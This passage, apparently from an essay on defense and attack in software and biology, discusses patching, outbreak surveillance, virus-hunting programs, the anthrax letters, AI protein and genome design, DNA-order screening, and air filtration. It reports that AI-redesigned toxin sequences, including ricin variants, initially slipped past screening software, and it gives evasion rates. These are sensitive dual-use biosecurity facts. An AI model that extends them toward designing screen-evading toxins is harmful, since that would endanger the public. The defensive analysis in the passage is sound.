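Operators can also fail to patch because they don't know what software they run. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes how some spent the day of the release working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the update and how to confirm it had worked. A software inventory would have saved them much of that time.

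A filter in front of a vulnerable system can block some attacks without changing the system. Cloudflare's firewall stopped the PaperCut attacker at one target, and a firewall for WordPress sites blocked more than 74,000 attempts and probes against the PHP flaws. The company that runs a filter can update it for all its customers within minutes and withdraw a bad rule almost as quickly. But filters can miss a new version of an attack, and one PHP developer said updating PHP was the only real mitigation. Some websites went offline until they could update, though this is rarely an option for a hospital.

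Other protections limit what an intruder can do. Anthropic recommends secure default settings, multi-factor authentication, and detailed logs because they help even if a patch comes late. Some PaperCut victims had installed the print software on the same server that managed accounts for their whole network, so one break-in gave the attacker both. If the two had been on separate machines, breaking into the print software would not by itself have given the attacker the account server, even without the patch.

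A hospital can protect an unsupported scanner by keeping it off the internet and letting it communicate only with the few computers that need its images. Nobody has to find the scanner's flaw or build an exploit to do this, so attackers don't get a patch to study.

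## Which biological defenses also supply the means of attack

A hospital can keep an old scanner off the internet, but its patients and staff have to breathe the same air, and a software update can't protect them. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine in less than two days, according to *Pandemic virus prediction and the proliferation of accessible weapons of mass destruction* (Esvelt, 2021), congressional testimony by a biotechnologist at MIT. American regulators authorized the vaccine about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome. In between, Moderna had to test it on 30,000 volunteers and build up production, and nurses then had to inject people one at a time.

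An epidemic keeps growing during that wait. If cases double every $d$ days, then over $T$ days they multiply by

$$2^{T/d}$$

Vaccine developers hope to cut the wait for a new vaccine to 100 days. In that time, cases that double every five days would still grow about a millionfold unless something slowed them, while cases that double every 20 days would grow only 32-fold. *How to secure the DNA supply chain*, from the think tank IFP, predicts that the response to a biological attack in the near future would look much like the one to Covid-19, with lockdowns and a long wait for treatments. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, quoted in The Course Correct, sees "an asymmetry between attack and defense in biology", though he thinks better technology might shift the balance toward defense.

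Finding weaknesses also helps defenders less in biology than in software, because software maintainers can remove the flaws they find but doctors can't remove the features of human cells that viruses exploit. Identifying a new biological threat helps defenders only if it leads to some protection, while an attacker may be able to use the discovery immediately. A finished vaccine usually reveals much less about how to attack than a software patch does, so most of the danger comes from the research that precedes the vaccine.

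### Watching for outbreaks

"Surveillance" can mean either detecting diseases that are already spreading or collecting unknown viruses that might spread one day. An attacker could gain very different things from each.

Wastewater monitoring is an example of detection. A laboratory can test sewage for a particular virus or use metagenomic sequencing, which reads the genetic material of everything in the sample. Esvelt told Congress that sequencing enough samples would reliably detect any fast-growing biological threat, including one nobody had thought to test for.

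The Nucleic Acid Observatory (2025) is trying this. By July 2025, its system for detecting genetic engineering had checked 892 billion pairs of short genetic readings. It flagged 413 that seemed to combine material from different sources, or about one in two billion, which is few enough for people to examine. The project described 43 of them as "benign positives". It also found that sewage testing detects the Covid-19 virus readily but cold viruses less well, so a network that relies on sewage alone could miss some outbreaks. The Observatory was expanding a swab-sampling program in Boston.

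More sensitive monitoring gives an earlier warning. Suppose one system notices an epidemic when 1 person in 100 has caught the disease, and a better one notices at 1 in 1,000. If cases double every five days, the better system raises the alarm

$$5 \times \log_2 10 \approx 17 \text{ days}$$

sooner. That is too little time to make a vaccine, but enough to hand out masks and start testing travelers.

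Monitoring does well on all three tests for cyberdefenses. It doesn't require anyone to make or identify a new pathogen, and it detects only pathogens that are already circulating. An attacker might learn which places the network doesn't sample, but that would help them much less than a weapon would.

### Hunting for viruses before they spread

In October 2021, the US Agency for International Development (USAID) launched a much riskier kind of surveillance, a $125 million program called DEEP VZN that looked for unknown viruses in wildlife. DT Next reports that it targeted coronaviruses, filoviruses such as Ebola, and paramyxoviruses such as Nipah. Washington State University, which led the project, expected to collect more than 800,000 samples and find 8,000 to 12,000 new viruses. Researchers would then assess which might threaten people.

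Supporters of such programs think finding a dangerous virus before its first human case gives vaccine developers a head start. The discovery could also show health workers where to keep people away from infected animals. The viruses exist whether or not anyone catalogs them, and five pandemics since 1889 have each killed more than a million people. USAID called the program "a critical next step" in dealing with diseases that pass from animals to humans.

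Esvelt's objection begins with what an attacker would need. Someone who wants to start a pandemic has to know which virus would cause one and then obtain it. He argued that many people could manage the second step, while nobody had credible knowledge of a suitable new virus. More than two million people had earned relevant doctorates in 30 years. He assumed that one in twenty had some suitable training and that one in twenty of those was skilled enough, which gives

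$$2{,}000{,}000 \times \tfrac{1}{20} \times \tfrac{1}{20} = 5{,}000$$

people. Both fractions are guesses. If each were one in fifty, the answer would be 800, but his argument would hold for that number too.

An attacker who has a catalog of asteroids still needs a deflector, whereas in Esvelt's account of biology, the means of attack are already widespread and attackers lack only a catalog of pathogens to use.

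He also doubted that the catalog would help defenders much. Designing a vaccine now takes days, but testing it on people is slow. Researchers can't test how well a vaccine prevents a disease nobody has unless they infect volunteers with a virus that may never have reached humans. There are also so many animal viruses that researchers would probably prepare for the wrong ones. Scientists had already spent well over $100 million on the search without finding a truly credible threat. This suggests the benefits had been small, but it also means the danger Esvelt described had not yet materialized.

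A break-even calculation shows how much the answer depends on human behavior. Suppose natural pandemics happen once every 20 years, and virus discovery would prevent a share $s$ of them. If $M$ people could turn its findings into a pandemic, discovery reduces the number of pandemics only if each person's annual chance of starting one is below

$$r = \frac{0.05\,s}{M}$$

With 5,000 people and perfect prevention, the threshold is 1 in 100,000 per year. If discovery prevents only a tenth of natural pandemics, the threshold falls to 1 in a million. Nobody knows the true rate. Most skilled biologists don't want to hurt anyone, and many attempts would fail. But Esvelt points out that an attacker could release several viruses in several places, which would make each attack worse than a natural pandemic.

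Publishing a software fix can do more harm than good when few users install it and attackers would not have found the flaw themselves. Identifying a new animal virus carries a similar risk, because hardly anyone has protection against it and Esvelt thinks attackers are unlikely to find it on their own. Small groups can't search on the necessary scale. Powerful states could, but they have little use for a weapon that would kill their own people, whether it is a virus or a large asteroid. Esvelt's argument for holding back would be weaker if AI made the search feasible for small groups, since holding back would then delay attackers less.

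White House officials shared his concern. BMJ Group's *Move follows concerns that the $125 million dollar project could inadvertently ignite* reports that in December 2021 Jason Matheny and Daniel Gastfriend privately advised USAID's administrator, Samantha Power, to shut the program down. They and other critics feared that an accident could start the pandemic the program was meant to prevent. Senator Jim Risch says in *Risch on termination of virus hunting program* that he held up its funding. In July 2023, USAID told Senate aides that it was ending DEEP VZN, and it later cited "the relative risks and impact of our programming".

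The retreat went further in June 2025, when the National Institutes of Health (NIH) stopped work at ten centers that studied emerging infections, a network with a projected budget of $82 million. SafetyNews reports that an order to one center called the research "unsafe" but did not explain the risks. According to GHTC's *Innovation interrupted*, which describes the situation as of March 2026, the stoppage also disrupted early warning of Lassa fever and other dangerous viruses in West Africa.

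Esvelt had made a narrower proposal, that the government stop funding experiments that establish whether a particular virus could cause a pandemic. He estimated that these make up considerably less than 1 percent of virology. The money would go to early warning, and work on reducing contact between people and infected animals would continue. Ending a whole network stops the detection work along with the risky experiments, so it gives up much of the protection his proposal would have kept.

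### The anthrax letters

People who work on biological defense can also misuse the dangerous knowledge and materials they have access to. In the autumn of 2001, letters containing anthrax spores killed five people in the United States and made 17 others ill. The FBI closed its investigation in February 2010, concluding that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the Army's main biodefense laboratory, had sent the letters on his own. Ivins had spent years working on anthrax vaccines and had helped the FBI analyze evidence early in the case. He died by suicide in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the evidence against him.

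The FBI linked the spores to a flask in Ivins's care partly through their genetics. It asked a National Academies committee to review the science. In 2011, the committee found that the genetic evidence was consistent with the flask being the source but did not prove it, and that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from. The FBI replied that it had based its conclusion on the whole investigation, including Ivins's behavior and working hours.

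The committee's reservation is about who was responsible, and it doesn't remove the wider danger. The committee confirmed that the letters contained the Ames strain, which laboratories used in vaccine research. If the FBI was right, the attacker was the sort of person an access program for defenders would admit. Checking customers would not have stopped him, since he already had the material. Anthrax also doesn't normally spread from person to person, so the harm was limited to people the spores reached. An insider with a contagious virus might do much more damage.

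The United States responded to the letters by greatly expanding research on biological defense. That produced new vaccines and treatments, but it also gave more people access to dangerous pathogens. Limiting how many laboratories hold them and requiring two people to be present for the riskiest work would reduce the danger from one disturbed employee without ending the research.

### Models that forecast and design

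*Learning from prepandemic data to forecast viral escape* (Thadani, Gurev and colleagues, 2023) describes EVEscape, an AI model that predicts which mutations would help a virus avoid the antibodies people already have. Although it was trained only on data from before 2020, it predicted the later variation in the Covid-19 virus about as accurately as large laboratory experiments did. Vaccine makers could use such forecasts to prepare for a variant before it becomes common, but an attacker might also want a list of mutations that help a virus evade immunity.

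The danger of the list depends largely on whether the virus is already circulating. A virus that infects millions of people produces an enormous number of mutations, so the successful ones will probably appear soon anyway. A forecast then gives vaccine makers time and adds fairly little to an attacker's options. For a virus that isn't spreading among people, there is usually no widely used vaccine to update, so the benefit is smaller, and the forecast reveals mutations that might not have arisen naturally for decades. Publishing general methods and forecasts for seasonal viruses is therefore easier to justify than publishing detailed forecasts for rare, deadly ones.

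Models that design proteins have many more uses. *Protein design, generative AI and biological security* describes proteins that capture a pathogen so that a test can detect it, and others that attach to influenza or Covid-19 viruses and might become treatments. The same models could help someone design a harmful protein. Refusing to build them would mean losing a great deal of medical benefit, and many are already freely available.

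AI can also design whole viral genomes. King, Driscoll and colleagues tested about 300 AI-designed genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 worked (*Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models*, 2025). Doctors might one day use such viruses against infections that resist antibiotics. The developers of the underlying model had excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from its training data.

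That filter may work better than Moonshot's attempt to remove hacking from Kimi K3.1 Pro, because a model can learn much about bacteria without data on human viruses. As with Kimi, further training could undo the filter's effect, so the protection also depends on who can get the most sensitive data.

Few biological AI models have documented safeguards. Shaping Tomorrow's *The Homology Trap* (2026) cites a February 2026 database in which Epoch AI found documented safeguards for only 3.2 percent of 1,196 models, or about 38, and a documented risk assessment for only 2.5 percent. Many of the models are probably harmless, so the other 97 percent don't necessarily need safeguards, but for most models nobody has published an assessment of whether they do.

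### Checking orders for DNA

A design on a computer can't infect anyone. To make a designed protein, a laboratory usually orders DNA from a manufacturer, which can check both the order and the customer. IFP considers this step the most promising place to intervene until better defenses are ready.

Screening software compares each order with known dangerous sequences, and it handles familiar threats well. Laird, Flyangolts and colleagues (2025), in *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset*, found that every tool they tested caught more than 95 percent of the dangerous sequences in a standard set. But an AI-redesigned protein may have a quite different sequence from the original and still do the same thing, so the software may miss it.

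In October 2023, the Microsoft researchers Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann tested whether such redesigns would get past the software. In their first attempt, versions of the toxin ricin got through almost unnoticed. The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025) reports that when they presented the result at a workshop, the White House biosecurity official Greg McKelvey advised them not to distribute the paper. McKelvey also raised concerns with USAID about DEEP VZN.

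The researchers then organized a larger test with the developers of four screening tools and published the results in *Science* in October 2025. The table combines figures from AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025), Ticong's *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens* (2025), and an earlier version of the paper, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, by Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues.

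| What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Harmful proteins they started from | 72, mostly toxins |
| Redesigned sequences | 76,080 |
| Share that one of the tools caught before repairs | About 23% |
| Average share that the tools caught after repairs | 72% |
| The same average, counting only designs judged likelier to work | 97% |

The last two rows differ because many of the redesigned proteins would probably do nothing. Missing a design that doesn't work is harmless, so 97 percent is the more useful figure. That figure still depends on a computer's estimate of which designs would work, because the researchers made none of the proteins.

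Later evidence is fairly reassuring. A laboratory test with harmless stand-ins suggested that the design tools may not yet be good enough to produce proteins that both work and evade the repaired software (Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues, *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*, 2025). In a harder test of the same four screening tools, two held up without changes, and upgraded versions of the other two improved (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, July 2026). The researchers still expect this kind of screening to become less effective as AI design improves.

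The project raised a deflection dilemma in the strict sense, because to repair the defense, the researchers had to create thousands of designs that evaded it. They handled the flaw much as security researchers handle a zero-day. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* describes how they consulted the company's cybersecurity staff and kept the flaw confidential while developers worked on repairs. The journal *Science* rejected the first version of the paper because it was too vague to reproduce. The team then arranged for a nonprofit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, to hold the sensitive data and decide who could see it. The journal had never used such an arrangement.

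This is one part of biology where patching works, because the repair had to reach only a small number of software developers and the companies that use their tools, not billions of human bodies. Failed attempts are also riskier for an attacker here than in software. A hacker's AI agents can retry a failed break-in many times, but someone who orders DNA has to give the company a name and an address.

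#### Orders that nobody checks

Good software doesn't help if a company doesn't use it. Screening in the United States was still voluntary in late 2025, AIChE reports, and some laboratories own machines that make DNA on the spot. Esvelt estimated in 2021 that members of the main industry group, who agree to screen, had about 80 percent of the market. If that were still true and dangerous orders were spread evenly, tools that catch 97 percent would stop

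$$0.80 \times 0.97 \approx 78\%$$

of them. Perfect software would raise this to only 80 percent, but getting every company to use today's software would raise it to 97 percent. Criminals don't choose suppliers at random, so the benefit of universal screening is probably even larger.

A law could close this gap. Shaping Tomorrow describes a possible future in which a US Senate bill, S.3741, makes screening mandatory but bases it on similarity to known sequences, just as AI makes similarity a poor guide to which sequences are dangerous. That is a good reason to write the law so that screening is judged by its results, with regular tests against new designs, but it doesn't justify leaving screening voluntary in the meantime.

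False alarms are another drawback of screening. James Diggans of the DNA company Twist Bioscience told reporters that "close to zero" people have tried to order malicious proteins, according to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*. If, to use invented numbers, one order in a million were malicious and the software wrongly flagged 1 percent of the rest, reviewers would see about 10,000 innocent orders for each malicious one. Checking who the customer is helps reviewers sort these quickly, since an order for a toxin gene is less suspicious when it comes from a toxicology laboratory.

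#### Screening for what a protein does

In *Beyond sequence similarity*, Abel, Alexanian and colleagues (2026) call for software that predicts whether a protein would do something harmful, even if it doesn't resemble a known threat. They think this is feasible because it is a narrower task than predicting everything a protein does. A small model might only have to rule out one kind of toxin. Wittmann and colleagues reported in July that no system of this kind was ready for routine use.

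Such a model must be trained on examples, and detailed data on which changes leave a toxin working would also help someone who wanted to make one. As the screening improves, developing it becomes more like weapons research. Abel and colleagues would start with well-known toxins, because scientists have already published so much about them that new data adds little danger. For less familiar threats, secure institutions would hold the data, and the companies that check orders would receive only the finished model or send their orders to a protected service. The companies could then screen orders without holding most of the dangerous information, although the institution that holds the data could still employ someone like Ivins.

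### Protection that works against any pathogen

Some medicines protect against many threats. In 2021, NIH began a $577 million program to find drugs against whole families of viruses. Zimmer and Mandavilli (2025) describe a promising one that stops Ebola and related viruses from entering cells. The government has since cut the program. It also canceled $766 million in contracts for mRNA vaccines against possible pandemic flu, according to KFF Health News' *In Axing mRNA Contract, Trump Delivers Another Blow to US Biosecurity*. Neither effort depended on finding new viruses in the wild, so the cuts reduced protection without making virus discovery safer.

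Clean air needs even less knowledge of the enemy. In a well-mixed room, the amount of virus that people breathe in is roughly proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\text{air changes per hour}}$$

if a filtered room counts each roomful of cleaned air as one change. Suppose ventilation provides two changes an hour and portable filters add four. Exposure falls by two thirds, and under the usual model of airborne infection a 20 percent chance of catching the disease falls to about 7 percent. A high-grade filter captures at least 99.97 percent of the particles that are hardest to trap. People can also build an effective cleaner from a fan and ordinary furnace filters for about $100.

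Even partial protection can slow an epidemic a great deal. Suppose each patient infects 2.5 others on average, half of them in rooms where filters would cut infections by two thirds. The average falls to about 1.7. If each round of infection takes five days, 100 days contain 20 rounds, and the epidemic's potential growth falls from

$$2.5^{20} \approx 91 \text{ million-fold} \qquad \text{to} \qquad 1.67^{20} \approx 27{,}000\text{-fold}$$

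Both numbers ignore everything else that slows an epidemic, such as people staying at home or becoming immune.

Filters and germicidal lights have performed less well in trials in real buildings than the physics suggests they should. Brainard, Jones and colleagues (2023) reviewed 32 studies of these and similar devices and found little good evidence that they reduce illness. This is partly because people also catch diseases in places without filters, so equipping one building only partly protects its occupants. Also, few of the studies were large or careful enough to detect a modest benefit.

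Germicidal ultraviolet light shows the same contrast. Eadie, Hiwar and colleagues (2022) reduced live airborne bacteria in a room-sized chamber by more than 98 percent using lamps that emit far-UVC, a kind of ultraviolet light that barely penetrates skin. Shoubridge, Brass and colleagues (2025) tested a more conventional ultraviolet system in Australian homes for older people. It made no clear difference to the infection rate in each study period, which was the trial's main measure, though a secondary analysis found about 12 percent fewer respiratory infections overall. Large trials that treat most of the rooms people share would better show what these lamps could do in a pandemic.

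The evidence justifies installing filters where air is poor and paying for those trials, but not promising that filters and lamps in buildings will stop a pandemic by themselves. Filters also remove smoke and other pollution, which strengthens the case for the investment. Studying a filter or a lamp teaches an attacker almost nothing about making a pathogen.

Respirators protect people wherever they go. A government planning a biological attack could also give them to its own soldiers, but it can already buy them. The larger problem is having enough in the right places, since essential workers such as nurses and power-plant operators need them on the first day of an outbreak, possibly before anyone has identified the disease. Esvelt wants comfortable respirators for these workers that protect at least as well as today's powered models, which cost about $1,000 each. Equipping ten million workers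 at that price would cost $10 billion. Reusable rubber masks with replaceable filters often cost less than $50, which would bring the total below $500 million, but they are tiring to wear and protect less well.
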